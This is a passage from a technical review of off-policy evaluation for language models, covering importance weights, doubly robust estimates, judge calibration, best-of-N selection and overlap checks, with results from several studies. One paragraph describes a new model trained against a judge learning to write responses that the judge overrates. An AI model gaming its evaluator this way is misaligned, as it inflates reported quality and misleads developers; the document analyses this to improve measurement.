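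Even saved probabilities can be wrong, because many systems do not sample from the model's full distribution. In *top-p sampling*, the system keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability such as 0.95, and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Li and colleagues list this as one reason why reported probabilities differ from those that produced the text. If the kept tokens have an average total probability of 0.98, the raw probability of a 200-token response is too low by a factor of about 57. Truncation also removes overlap for some responses, since the old model could never have written a response containing a token outside the kept set.

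Tokenization causes a further problem, because the same text can often be split into tokens in several ways and scoring gives the probability of only one of them. A developer who saved the text but not the tokens may score a different split from the one the model produced. Li and colleagues recommend passing the original token numbers along with the text, but this does not help when the new model uses a different tokenizer from the old one. The developer can then compare the probabilities of whole responses but not of individual tokens, and each probability still covers only one way of splitting the text.

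Scoring also requires everything the old model saw before it answered, which may include a system prompt that the provider's customers cannot see. Oyama and colleagues found that small changes to a prompt, such as adding "Let's think step by step" or repeating the question, shifted the probabilities of responses systematically across models. Errors from a missing system prompt will therefore not average out over a log. Many recent models also write hidden reasoning before they answer. The probability of the visible answer is then an average over all the reasoning that could have preceded it, which nobody can compute exactly. A developer who has the reasoning can weight it together with the answer, but this adds hundreds or thousands of tokens to the product.

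The old model wrote the logged text, so any other distribution gives that text a lower log-probability on average. Scoring the text with a slightly wrong version of the old model therefore tends to make the probabilities too low and the weights too large, which can do far more damage than weights that are too small.

### Weights without probabilities

If an interface returns only text, the developer can train a classifier to tell the new model's responses from the old one's. With n old and N new responses, the estimated weight is

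ŵ = (n/N) × P(new | x, y) / P(old | x, y)

Xiang and colleagues used such weights for the doubly robust estimates in their tests on real models. Suppose the classifier was trained on equal numbers of responses from the old and new models. A response with a 90% predicted probability of being new gets a weight of 9, and one with a 99.9% probability gets 999. Small errors in the predicted probabilities therefore matter most where the weights are largest. If the two models' styles are easy to tell apart, the classifier will give every logged response a near-zero probability of being new, so all the weights will be close to zero and the correction will disappear.

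The estimated ratio also depends on which features of the text the classifier uses. *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* calls the representation of high-dimensional text the key bottleneck for methods that estimate such ratios. A classifier can separate two models perfectly by a feature such as an opening greeting, even if that feature has no effect on the labels.

Some training methods avoid extreme weights by using the geometric mean of the token ratios instead of their product. *VESPO* explains why this gives the wrong weight. If every token ratio is 1.01, the correct weight is 2.7 for a 100-token response and 145 for a 500-token response, but the geometric mean is 1.01 for both. The geometric mean may be a sensible way to stabilise training, but a doubly robust estimate that uses it loses the guarantee that comes from correct weights.

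### What judges get wrong

The outcome model has a different weakness. Developers fit or calibrate it on the old models' responses and then use it on the new model's.

More labels of the same kind may not help. Xiang and colleagues combined the verdicts of five small LLM judges and trained the combination on labeled responses from three Llama and Qwen models. They used it to predict the win rate of a mixture of responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from people. The true win rate was 0.870, and the direct estimate was off by 0.252 with 800 labels and by 0.256 with 1,600. Since a win rate cannot exceed 1, the judges must have underrated the new responses, putting their win rate at about 0.61.

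A stronger judge, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters), did better but was still off by 0.164 on the same mixture and by 0.159 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, it was off by 0.153 for GPT-4 and by 0.228 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Errors of this size would hide most differences between successive versions of a model. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* notes that judges' errors can be systematic, in which case averaging over more responses does not remove them.

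Calibration can itself pull an estimate towards the old model's value. A calibrated score is the share of responses with a given verdict that people liked, which depends on how common good responses were in the calibration data. Landesberg and Narayan tested this effect on pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena with a true win rate of about 0.51. The estimate was 0.14 too low when they calibrated the judge on data with a win rate of 0.30, and 0.14 too high when the calibration data had a win rate of 0.70. A developer who calibrated on an old model that won 30% of comparisons would therefore miss two thirds of the improvement in a new model that wins 51%. Another method, which corrects for the judge's rates of false positives and false negatives, had almost no bias in this test, but its intervals were nine times as wide when the calibration data did match the test data.

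Landesberg and Narayan note that LLM judges often favor longer responses whatever their quality. When they added length to the calibration, they ranked 94.4% of model pairs correctly, up from 91.8%, but the estimated values did not become more accurate. Judges may also favor their own writing. When GPT-4o-mini graded its own programs, its calibrated scores were 0.065 higher than the programs' test results justified, which Landesberg and Narayan attribute to self-preference.

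The judge cannot assess some responses. One measure of how well a judge separates good responses from bad ones is the share of good responses it accepts minus the share of bad ones it accepts. This is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In Landesberg and Narayan's tests, it averaged 0.41 for people's preferences and only 0.05 for the correctness of computer code. A judge that can hardly tell working code from broken code will score a new model only slightly higher for writing more code that works.

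The new model's training can make these errors worse. If the developer trained it to score well with the same judge, or a similar one, it will have learned to write responses that the judge overrates. For example, suppose the true quality of a model's responses and the judge's errors are independent and both have a standard deviation of 0.1. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 responses raises the score by 0.25 on average, but only half of that gain is an improvement in quality, and the rest is the judge's error.

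Judges do not always fail on a new model, however. Landesberg and Narayan calibrated a cheap judge on one Llama model's responses and tested it on four other policies. Its average error was indistinguishable from zero for a copy of the model, the same model with a different system prompt, and a much larger Llama model. It failed only on deliberately unhelpful responses, which it overrated by 0.31. The reference labels came from GPT-5, not people, so the test could not detect errors that GPT-5 shared with the cheap judge.

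### Why the errors fall on the same responses

These errors do little harm where the judge is accurate, but for generated text the judge is likely to be inaccurate where the weights are wrong. If the new model often writes a response that the old one rarely wrote, that response has a large weight, and the judge has few labelled examples from which to learn how people rate it.

The weight of such a response is also hard to compute, because the response contains tokens to which the old model gave low probabilities, and scoring errors affect those the most. Yu and colleagues found that two engines' log-odds for a token differed by about the same amount whether the token was likely or unlikely, but that this difference changed the probability ratio more for unlikely tokens. If the log-odds differ by 1, the ratio changes by less than 2% for a token with a probability of 0.99 and by a factor of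 about 2.5 for one with a probability of 0.1.

Length can affect both parts at once. Suppose the old model gave short answers of 100 tokens 95% of the time and long answers of 300 tokens 5% of the time, and the new model gives each half the time. The correct weights are 0.53 for short answers and 10 for long ones. The judge is accurate on short answers but overrates long ones by 0.10, so the direct estimate is 0.05 too high. The old model used top-p sampling, but the developer computes the probabilities of its answers without allowing for this. If the tokens kept at each step had a total probability of 0.99 on average, the weights are too large by a factor of 2.7 for short answers and 20 for long ones.

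The correction should be −0.05, but it is 0.05 × 10 × 20.4 × (−0.10) = −1.02. This makes the doubly robust estimate 0.97 too low, for a quantity that must lie between 0 and 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights reduces the error to −0.038, slightly smaller in size than the judge's own error. It cannot remove the error, because the mistake inflates the weights of long answers, which are the ones the judge overrates, more than those of short answers.

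New capabilities are a more extreme case. If the new model solves a kind of problem that the old model never solved, the log contains no correct solutions to such problems, so it has no labels for them. A judge that cannot check the solutions will misjudge them, and even exact weights cannot correct its error.

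## What tests on language models have found

The doubts raised so far come from formulas, simulations and separate measurements of the two parts. Four studies computed the complete doubly robust estimate on language model data, or close imitations of it, and compared it with simpler estimates. The studies differ most in how they obtained the weights. Landesberg and Narayan scored stored text under both models, and Xiang and colleagues trained a classifier. Bhargava and colleagues limited each prompt to seven possible responses, which makes the weights easy to calculate. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, studied new policies that differ from the old one only in how they select a response, so a simple formula gives the weights.

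### Weights from scoring stored text

Landesberg and Narayan took 5,000 opening prompts in English from Chatbot Arena and had five policies answer each one. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt. The other four were an identical copy with a different random seed, the same model with another system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy that gave deliberately confusing, unhelpful answers. Scoring failed on 39 prompts, which left 4,961. GPT-5 graded every response from 0 to 1, and the study treated these grades as the truth. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, which costs about a sixteenth as much.

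Each run used between 500 and 5,000 prompts and revealed GPT-5's grades for 5% to 100% of the sample, to calibrate the judge. Every one of the 13 estimators went through 1,250 runs. These are averages over all of them:

| Method | Policy pairs in the right order | RMSE | Standard error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated judge | 90.9% | 0.083 | 0.004 | 0% |
| Direct | 91.8% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 85% |
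| Direct, calibrated with length | 94.4% | 0.026 | 0.007 | 86% |
| Weighted, raw weights | 38.3% | 0.160 | 0.182 | 98% |
| Weighted, stabilised weights | 47.1% | 0.025 | 0.096 | 99% |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 78.3% | 0.046 | 0.037 | 99% |
| Doubly robust, stabilised weights | 90.9% | 0.022 | 0.023 | 99% |
| Doubly robust, stabilised, with length | 94.1% | 0.026 | 0.024 | 99% |

Weighting alone ranked pairs of policies no better than guessing, which would put half of them in the right order. Combining the judge with the raw weights raised the figure to 78%, but the judge did better alone. To stabilise the weights, Landesberg and Narayan replaced them with a function of the judge's score that averages 1. The doubly robust estimate then ranked policies about as well as the direct one, although they had expected it to do better.

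The raw weights were poor even for the identical copy. Its exact weights are all 1, so its effective sample size should be 100% of the log, but the computed weights gave 26%. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.7 in the weights instead of 0. For the other three policies, the effective sample size was 20 to 35 records out of 4,961, or less than 1%.

Stabilising the weights raised the effective sample sizes to between 82% and 99%, yet weighting alone still ordered only 47% of pairs correctly. The effective sample size is highest when all the weights are equal, even if they should not be. For the policy with the changed system prompt it reached 95%, so the weights, which averaged 1, had a standard deviation of only 0.22. When weights vary this little, the weighted estimate cannot differ much from the logging policy's average. This probably also explains why weighting alone had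 a small RMSE, since the RMSE leaves out the unhelpful policy and the remaining policies were of similar quality.

Landesberg and Narayan blame both scoring errors and poor overlap, and prove a bound on how precise weighting can be when the old model rarely writes what the new one typically writes. They acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the two causes, but argue that stabilising the weights should have improved the ranking more if scoring errors were the only problem. This argument is weak, because flattening wrong weights does not recover the information that the right ones would have held.

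The doubly robust intervals contained the true value 99% of the time, more often than they should have, so the method did not produce false confidence in this benchmark. However, its standard error was about three times that of the direct estimate, so it would need roughly ten times as much data to be as precise. A combination of several doubly robust estimates did better, with 96% coverage, a standard error of 0.013 and 92% of pairs ranked correctly.

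The direct intervals in the table are too narrow because they do not fully account for the uncertainty from calibrating the judge on a small sample. When Landesberg and Narayan recalibrated the judge in every bootstrap sample and corrected the estimate for bias, the intervals contained the true value between 93% and 99% of the time in the eight settings they tried. The uncalibrated judge's intervals never contained the true value.

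The near-tie between the direct and doubly robust estimates is weaker evidence about double robustness than it appears, because this benchmark used an unusual correction. The standard correction averages r − q̂, the label minus the prediction. Landesberg and Narayan replaced r with a calibrated judge score and subtracted a second calibrated score, from a fit that excluded the part of the data being scored. Both come from the same judge score, so they differ only because the two fits used slightly different records. If the judge overrates confusing answers by 0.31, both scores contain that error and it cancels in the subtraction, so even exact weights could not have corrected the estimate. The design is reasonable if the judge's score captures everything that matters for the expected grade, but in that case the direct estimate needs no correction.

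Other features of the benchmark also favor the direct estimate. The RMSE and coverage figures exclude the unhelpful policy, on which the calibrated judge failed. The benchmark treats the average grade of the same fresh responses that the direct estimate scores as the true value, so chance differences between those responses count as real differences between policies. One of the ten pairs compares the logging policy with an identical copy, and weighting old responses gives no information about which of the two happened to produce better fresh responses.

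Landesberg and Narayan also publish a software library for this task, whose recommended default is the direct estimate with calibration. With 5,000 prompts and grades on 5% of them, this method ordered 99% of pairs correctly for about $4, compared with $55 for having GPT-5 grade everything. That was its best setting, so its average of 94% is a better guide to what a developer should expect.

### Weights from a classifier

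Xiang and colleagues used people's preferences as the ground truth and treated every model as a black box, so they had no model probabilities to use. They tested four target policies. Two came from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models that includes responses from many models, and two came from Chatbot Arena. The Arena tests used Koala-13B, an early open model, as the logging policy and four other early open models as opponents. Each estimate used 1,400 to 1,600 labels.

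The table gives the average absolute error in the win rate. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for a trained combination of five small judges and the second is for their majority vote. The unweighted correction adds the judges' average error on the log. The optimal transport version is Xiang and colleagues' own method, which gives more weight to old responses that are similar in meaning to the new model's.

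| Target policy | True win rate | Weighted | Unweighted correction | Doubly robust | Optimal transport | Large judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and people | 0.870 | 0.263 | 0.105 / 0.097 | 0.129 / 0.123 | 0.071 / 0.066 | 0.164 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.843 | 0.273 | 0.139 / 0.122 | 0.125 / 0.125 | 0.103 / 0.088 | 0.159 |
| GPT-4 | 0.755 | 0.414 | 0.086 / 0.124 | 0.088 / 0.130 | 0.049 / 0.029 | 0.153 |
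| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.607 | 0.272 | 0.075 / 0.108 | 0.065 / 0.093 | 0.010 / 0.013 | 0.228 |

The doubly robust estimate was clearly more accurate than the judges alone. For the mixture of Claude and people, the small judges alone were off by 0.256 with the trained combination and 0.296 with the majority vote, and the correction removed about half of the first error and 58% of the second. In all eight comparisons, the doubly robust estimate with small judges was also more accurate than the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 judging alone.

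Most of the benefit came from subtracting the judges' average error on labelled responses, regardless of which responses were labelled. The weights contributed little. The unweighted correction was more accurate than the doubly robust estimate in five of the eight comparisons, and the two never differed by more than 0.026.

The doubly robust estimate did better when Xiang and colleagues replaced the neural text representation with simple counts of words and word pairs. These are the errors on Chatbot Arena with that representation:

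| Target policy and judge | Unweighted correction | Doubly robust | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, trained combination | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.013 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, trained combination | 0.023 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4, majority vote | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.114 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, majority vote | 0.108 | 0.036 | 0.007 |

Here the doubly robust estimate had a lower error than the unweighted correction every time. It had the lowest error in one row and tied for the lowest in another.

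The majority vote does not use the text representation, and the unweighted errors of 0.124 and 0.108 are the same in both tables. The improvement in the last two rows, from 0.130 to 0.105 and from 0.093 to 0.036, must therefore come from the classifier's weights. However, the error of the purely weighted estimate rose with word counts, from 0.414 to 0.438 for GPT-4 and from 0.272 to 0.322 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the improvement does not show that word counts gave more accurate weights. A developer without the true win rates could not have known which representation to use, although for GPT-3.5-Turbo with the majority vote that choice cut the doubly robust error by more than half.

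The experiments are small. Xiang and colleagues repeated each one ten times, but every repetition drew 1,400 to 1,600 labelled records from a pool of only 1,408 to 1,723, so the repetitions used almost the same data. The spread between the doubly robust estimates was at most 0.008 in the first table, but they would vary much more with a new log. The optimal transport estimates varied much more across repetitions, with standard deviations of up to 0.083. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the advantage of optimal transport over the doubly robust estimate is less than one and a half standard errors.

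Xiang and colleagues also tested only the basic doubly robust formula, which divides by the number of records and neither normalises nor clips the weights. The change from Koala-13B to GPT-4 is far larger than most developers would try to evaluate from a log. In one of their simulations, which had a milder change and an outcome model fitted to the log, the doubly robust error fell from 0.98 with 200 labels to 0.55 with 1,000, while the error of the unweighted correction stayed at 2.0.

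### Weights over a closed list

In both of these studies the weights were wrong by an unknown amount. Bhargava and colleagues, the earliest of the four, avoided this by fixing the possible responses in advance. They took 500 prompts from Nectar, a public preference dataset with seven responses to each prompt from popular language models. They computed the probability of each response under Phi-3 and under Llama 3 and rescaled the seven probabilities to add up to one. Phi-3 was the logging policy. The target was a blend of the two:

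π(y | x) = (1 − α) × Phi-3's probability + α × Llama 3's probability

The target is Phi-3 at α = 0 and Llama 3 at α = 1. The policies again produce ranked lists, and a policy's value is the chance that it puts a person's favorite first.

Ordinary weighting did worst at every list length. For lists of more than two responses, the most accurate method was weighting by the set of responses instead of their order, without any outcome model. The two doubly robust versions came next, with almost identical results. For lists of two, the direct estimate did well because people liked the best two responses about equally on most prompts. A constant prediction of 0.5 was therefore nearly right, and the weights only added noise.

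Doubly robust estimates did better in simulations by Bhargava and colleagues with seven possible responses and 3,000 records. When the outcome model had the right form, the doubly robust estimate with set weights was the most accurate and the ordinary doubly robust estimate came second. When the researchers added noise to the features that the outcome model used, the direct estimate became less accurate than the weighted ones, while the doubly robust estimates lost less accuracy. When ranking five policies, the doubly robust estimate with set weights was always among the best methods.

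The Nectar test is much easier than evaluating a new model on free text. Neither Phi-3 nor Llama 3 wrote the responses, and Llama 3 writing freely would usually produce something outside the list. Blending also keeps the target close to Phi-3. At α = 0.5, the blend gives every response at least half the probability that Phi-3 gives it, whereas a separately trained model may give a long response only a tiny fraction of that probability. The study shows that doubly robust estimates can work with language model probabilities when there are few options, such as when a system picks from a few prepared replies.

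### Best-of-N sampling

In *best-of-N sampling*, a model writes N responses to a prompt and a scoring model picks the one with the highest score, which improves the output without retraining the model. A developer who has labels on the model's ordinary responses may want to know how good the selected ones would be, and how large N should be. A larger N is not always better, because the scoring model is imperfect. Schweisthal and colleagues show a case in which the selected responses' scores keep rising with N while their accuracy peaks and then falls.

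The new policy writes nothing that the old one could not write, which makes the weights simple. For a response y, let F be the probability that a fresh response from the old model scores no higher than y, and let F⁻ be the probability that it scores strictly lower. Assume that different responses never have the same score. Then y is the winner if all N responses score no higher than y and at least one of them is y itself, which has probability Fᴺ − (F⁻)ᴺ. The old model's probability of writing y is F − F⁻. The weight is therefore

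w = (Fᴺ − (F⁻)ᴺ) / (F − F⁻)

If each individual response is very unlikely, F and F⁻ are almost equal, and the weight is close to N × Fᴺ⁻¹. It depends only on how y's score ranks among the old model's responses to the same prompt, and it is never larger than N.

| Old model's responses that score lower | Weight, N = 4 | Weight, N = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | practically 0 |
| 90% | 2.9 | practically 0 |
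| 99% | 3.9 | 20 |
| 99.9% | 4.0 | 198 |

The developer doesn't need any text probabilities. They draw M more responses to each logged prompt from the old model and count how many score lower than the logged one. If that number is L and no response repeats, the estimated weight is

ŵ = N × C(L, N − 1) / C(M, N − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of N − 1 rivals that the logged response would beat. Schweisthal and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average for every response as long as M is at least N − 1.

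Because of that property, using these weights instead of exact ones adds no bias. The counting error is random, averages zero for each response and is independent of that response's label, so its product with the judge's error also averages zero, however wrong the judge is. The same weights work for pairwise preferences if the opponent is the one in the log.

Schweisthal and colleagues tested this first on an artificial problem with 24 possible responses. Eight of them are poor, and the old policy chooses one of these only 4% of the time. The scoring model overrates the poor responses, so selection with a large N picks them too often, and the outcome model overrates them as well, by 0.4. With 4,096 labelled records and 300 repetitions, the results were:

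| N | Method | Bias | Interval width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Direct | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0% |
| 8 | Weighted | 0.002 | 0.097 | 94% |
| 8 | Doubly robust | 0.001 | 0.052 | 95% |
| 256 | Direct | 0.369 | 0.004 | 0% |
| 256 | Weighted | 0.002 | 0.377 | 89% |
| 256 | Doubly robust | 0.003 | 0.455 | 94% |

The doubly robust intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, even though the outcome model was badly wrong. This is consistent with the guarantee, since the weights were right on average. But at N = 256 the intervals extended almost 0.23 on either side of the estimate, for a success rate between 0 and 1. They were also wider than the weighted estimate's intervals, because a poor outcome model combined with large weights adds variance.

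The second test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with checkable answers. Schweisthal and colleagues stored 512 responses to every problem from each of three small models and scored them with two reward models, OASST and Skywork. They fitted the outcome model on 3,500 problems and evaluated on another 3,973, revealing whether the answer was correct for just one response per problem. At N = 256, over 500 repetitions, the RMSEs were:

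| Model and scorer | Direct | Weighted | Doubly robust | Coverage, doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, OASST | 0.097 | 0.156 | 0.102 | 90% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, OASST | 0.029 | 0.179 | 0.079 | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, OASST | 0.018 | 0.187 | 0.058 | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Skywork | 0.041 | 0.172 | 0.064 | 89% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 0.013 | 0.198 | 0.040 | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Skywork | 0.015 | 0.190 | 0.048 | 78% |

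The doubly robust estimate was nearly unbiased, with a bias of at most 0.008 in every row, and was much more precise than weighting alone. The direct estimate was still closer to the truth in all six rows, because its bias was smaller than the doubly robust estimate's random error. It lost this advantage at smaller values of N, where the weights vary less. The direct estimate's intervals never contained the true value at N = 256, because they were at most 0.007 wide and did not account for the judge's bias. The doubly robust intervals also missed the true value too often, but far less often than the direct ones.

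An overlap check explains the imprecision. The effective sample size fell from 3,973 at N = 1 to about 25 at N = 256, roughly as the weight formula predicts. With exact weights, the average squared weight at N = 256 is N²/(2N − 1), or about 128, which leaves 31 effective records. Estimating the ranks from only 511 other responses lowers that to about 23. At N = 512, the effective sample size was about 10, and only 0.5% of the problems had a weight above zero.

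Best-of-N is still a small change compared with a new model. The average log-weight over the selected responses is about ln N − 1, or 4.5 at N = 256. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, the estimate needs about 95 records, compared with millions in the earlier example of 800-token responses.

### Choosing N from the estimates

Schweisthal and colleagues also used the estimates to choose N. For each N up to 256, their rule computes a lower confidence bound on the improvement over ordinary sampling. It picks the N with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is above zero. They prove a "no-harm guarantee" that, with enough data, the rule picks an N worse than ordinary sampling at most 5% of the time.

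With 3,973 problems, the doubly robust version chose a harmful N more often in two of the six combinations. When OASST scored the responses, it did so in 12% of 100 runs for Llama and 14% for Qwen. Ordinary sampling was the best option for Qwen, and the average accuracy loss of 0.19 percentage points across all 100 runs amounts to about 1.4 points per harmful run. When N could go up to 512, the shares of harmful runs rose to 24% for Llama and 33% for Qwen. The intervals at large N are too narrow, so a lucky estimate can look like a proven improvement.

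The rule was still much better than picking the N with the highest doubly robust estimate, which did harm in 53% of runs for Llama and 73% for Qwen. The same rule with weighted estimates did harm in at most 1% of runs, but gained less where a large N helped. For Gemma with the Skywork scorer, the weighted version gained 16.2 points and the doubly robust version gained 20.6, out of a possible 23.7.

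Choosing N by the direct estimate gained at least as much as the doubly robust rule in five of the six combinations, and did no harm in those five. In the sixth, Qwen with OASST, it gave a harmful N in every run. Choosing by a biased estimate can thus work well as long as the bias does not change the order of the options, but the estimate alone does not show whether the order has changed.

### Known and estimated weights

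The studies differ most clearly in what more data can achieve. In the GSM8K test, the doubly robust error is almost all random, so it should shrink in proportion to 1/√n. For Gemma with the Skywork scorer, it would match the direct estimate's error of 0.041 at roughly 10,000 labelled problems and be smaller after that. For Qwen with OASST, matching the direct estimate would take about 40,000. The direct estimate's error would stay the same unless the developer also improved the judge.

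With classifier weights, more labels did little to reduce the error. Xiang and colleagues ran the GPT-3.5-Turbo test with 800 labels and again with 1,600. The doubly robust error fell from 0.077 to 0.065 with the trained combination of judges, and rose from 0.091 to 0.093 with the majority vote. Doubling the labels would have cut random error by about 30%, so most of the remaining error was probably bias from weights and judges that were both wrong.

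Weights can be extreme even when they are known. The best-of-N weights were right on average, but they left only 25 useful records out of almost 4,000, and the intervals missed the true value in up to a quarter of the repetitions. The weights that Landesberg and Narayan computed from stored text left about as few useful records, and the test on the identical copy shows that those weights were wrong as well as extreme.

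None of the four studies tested exact weights on free text from a separately trained model. Bhargava and colleagues had exact weights but only seven responses to choose from, and Schweisthal and colleagues had free text but no new model. A developer who saved the old model's probabilities for its logged responses would be in this situation. Their estimate would avoid the bias that wrong weights cause, but the best-of-N results suggest that it could easily be less accurate than a good judge's estimate.

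## Checks to run before believing an estimate

The four studies could compare their estimates with a known value, which a developer with a new model usually can't do. Several checks can still show that an estimate is unreliable. The first checks concern the weights and overlap and need no labels, so the developer can finish them before seeing any results.

### Do the weights average one?

Every weight depends on scoring, so the first step is to score some responses twice. Landesberg and Narayan require repeated scores to agree to within 10⁻⁷. They also require the log-probability of the prompt and response together to equal the sum of their separate log-probabilities. If either test fails, the developer should repair the scoring before going on. Neither test can detect a consistent mistake, such as scoring at temperature 1 when the old model sampled at 0.7.

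The next check is the average weight:

w̄ = (1/n) Σ ŵ

Exact weights have an expected value of 1 over the old model's responses. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) uses this as one of three checks, along with the effective sample size and the width of the confidence interval. An average far from 1 can come from scoring errors or from weights so extreme that the log contains none of the large ones. Either way, if the average is 0.6, the correction removes only 60% of an error that the judge makes on every response.

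A reasonable rule is to stop if the average weight w̄ is more than two standard errors from 1, or if its standard error is above about 0.1, which is too large to tell whether w̄ is close to 1. The developer has to run this check before normalising the weights, because normalising forces their average to 1.

Weights that are too high for some responses and too low for others can still average 1. To find such errors, the developer can compare any feature f of the text, such as length or the presence of a refusal, between the weighted log and the fresh responses:

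(1/n) Σ ŵ f(x, y) should be close to (1/N) Σ f(x′, y′)

Comparing how common a feature is in the weighted logs and in the new model's fresh responses requires no labels. In the example with brief and detailed responses, the wrong weights (0.8 for brief, 1.2 for detailed) average 0.88. After normalising, they imply that 27% of the new model's responses are detailed, but a count of its fresh responses would show 60%. If there is a clear mismatch on a feature that affects people's preferences, the developer should stop work on the estimate. Even if every feature the developer checked matches, the weights could still be wrong for other features.

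### How many records decide the result?

The effective sample size, (Σŵ)²/Σŵ², shows how unequal the weights are. The largest weight's share is

s = max ŵ / Σ ŵ

*Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (2026) treats a very small effective sample size, combined with a large value of the largest record's share of the total weight (s), as a sign that a few extreme records dominate. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) describes 1/s as a more conservative count of the useful records. The effective sample size always lies between 1/s and 1/s². If s is 20%, the effective sample size is between 5 and 25, however many records the log contains.

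By default, Landesberg and Narayan flag an effective sample size below 30% of the log, which limits the inflation of the variance to a factor of 3.3. But precision depends on the number of effective records, not on the fraction. When the weights average 1 and are unrelated to the size of the judge's errors, the standard error of the correction is roughly

(standard deviation of r − q̂) / √ESS

With a standard deviation of 0.5, 100 effective records give a standard error of 0.05. That is too large to detect an improvement of 0.05, even if 100 records is most of the log. The developer should stop if the standard error is too large for the decision at hand.

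Both measures can look too good when the log happens to be missing the responses that would have the largest weights. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) points out that approximating the variance of a weighted estimate is usually harder than computing the estimate.

The *tail index* is an attempt to look beyond the largest weights in the log. It measures how quickly weights become rarer as they get larger. If w₍₁₎ is the largest weight, w₍₂₎ the second largest and so on, Hill's estimate from the top k weights is

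1/α̂ = (1/k) Σ ln(w₍ⱼ₎ / w₍ₖ₎), summing over j = 1 to k

Landesberg and Narayan estimate the tail index of the weights from the k largest weights, using several values of k from 1% to 5% of the log. An index below 2 suggests that the weights have infinite variance. They attach a warning to results with an index between 1 and 2, and advise against drawing any conclusion from the log if the index is below 1.

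For language models, the index is a rough guide. Suppose responses have 200 tokens and the log-weights are normal, as in the earlier table. At s = 0.1 per token, the index is about 1.7 when computed from the top 5% of weights and 2.1 from the top 1%, so whether the weights pass depends on the choice of k, even though their variance is finite. The index is also noisy, with a relative standard error of about 32% when computed from the top 1% of a log of 1,000 records, which is only ten weights. An index well below 1 is still a good reason to stop, because exact weights have a finite average and so cannot have a true index below 1. Either the weights are wrong or the log is too small to show how their tail behaves.

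### Why stabilised weights pass these tests

The developer should run all these checks on the raw weights. For weights that average 1,

ESS / n = 1 / (1 + variance of the weights)

so anything that makes the weights more equal raises the effective sample size, whether or not the new weights are right. Landesberg and Narayan's stabilised weights are a blend of functions of the judge's score. One of the candidates for the blend is a constant weight of 1, and the procedure picks the blend with the lowest variance. By default, it then caps the variance of the weights at 1. This guarantees an effective sample size of at least 50%, so the stabilised weights pass the 30% threshold even if the two models never write similar text.

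In the example with brief and detailed responses, giving every record a weight of 1 doubles the effective sample size from 500 to 1,000. But the weighted estimate becomes 0.56, which is the old model's win rate, while the new model's is 0.68. The log still contains only 200 detailed responses, and the weights no longer correct for that shortage.

### The coverage-limited bound

Landesberg and Narayan derive a minimum standard error from how often the old model writes responses typical of the new one. For any set of responses T, let α be the share of the new model's responses that fall in T and β the share of the old model's.

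1. About βn logged responses are in T. The right weights have to raise the share of T from β to α, so they average α/β there.
2. The average of the squared weights in T is at least (α/β)². It exceeds this by a factor of 1 + χ², where χ² is the variance of the weights in T after dividing them by their average. Responses in T therefore contribute β × (α/β)² × (1 + χ²), or (α²/β)(1 + χ²), to the average squared weight over the whole log.
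3. People disagree, so labels vary even for a single response. If this variation has a standard deviation of at least σ for every response in T, then the variance of one weighted label is at least σ²(α²/β)(1 + χ²).
4. Averaging over n independent records divides the variance by n. Taking the square root gives

standard error ≥ σα/√(βn) × √(1 + χ²)

Landesberg and Narayan state the bound for weighted estimates, but the same steps apply to a doubly robust estimate with the right weights, because subtracting a prediction from a label does not change how much people disagree. In the example with 1,000 records, let T be the detailed responses, so that α = 0.6, β = 0.2, σ = 0.4 and χ² = 0. The bound on the standard error is then 0.017. The doubly robust estimate with an accurate judge had a standard error of 0.018, so even a perfect judge could reduce it only slightly.

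The bound is uninformative when the response fully determines the label, as when a program passes or fails its tests, because σ and the bound are then both zero. The proof also requires the right weights. Stabilised weights can give a smaller standard error, but the estimate then relies on the judge to correct what the weights no longer do.

### Target-typicality coverage

To apply the bound, Landesberg and Narayan define T by how predictable a response is to the new model. A response's average surprisal is

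−(1/number of tokens) × ln π(y | x)

They compute this for the new model's own responses and set a cut-off that 90% of those responses fall below, so α is 0.9. *Target-typicality coverage* estimates β as the share of logged responses below the same cut-off. It doesn't use the old model's probabilities, so errors in them cannot affect it.

Landesberg and Narayan advise against relying on the log if coverage is below 0.7, a default they set for logs of about 5,000 responses and differences of about 0.02 between policies. For two independent estimates with equal standard errors, the smallest difference that a 5% test detects 80% of the time is 2.8 × √2 standard errors. At β = 0.7 and χ² = 0, the bound gives a detectable difference of 0.02 if σ is about 0.33. For a win rate near 50%, σ can be close to 0.5, which raises the detectable difference to 0.03, or to 0.067 with only 1,000 responses.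 Developers should therefore use the bound to set a threshold for their own log. The Arena results don't narrow the choice much, because the identical copy scored 80% and the other policies at most 49%, so any threshold in between would have led to the same verdicts.

Low coverage is a reason to stop, but the weights can be unusable even when coverage is high. Most of the loss of precision usually comes from χ², which coverage does not measure. Reducing β from 0.7 to 0.2 less than doubles the bound. For the three Arena policies with low coverage, Landesberg and Narayan report that the standard error grows by a factor of 24 to 61, of which α/√β accounts for a factor of only 1.3 to 2.1.

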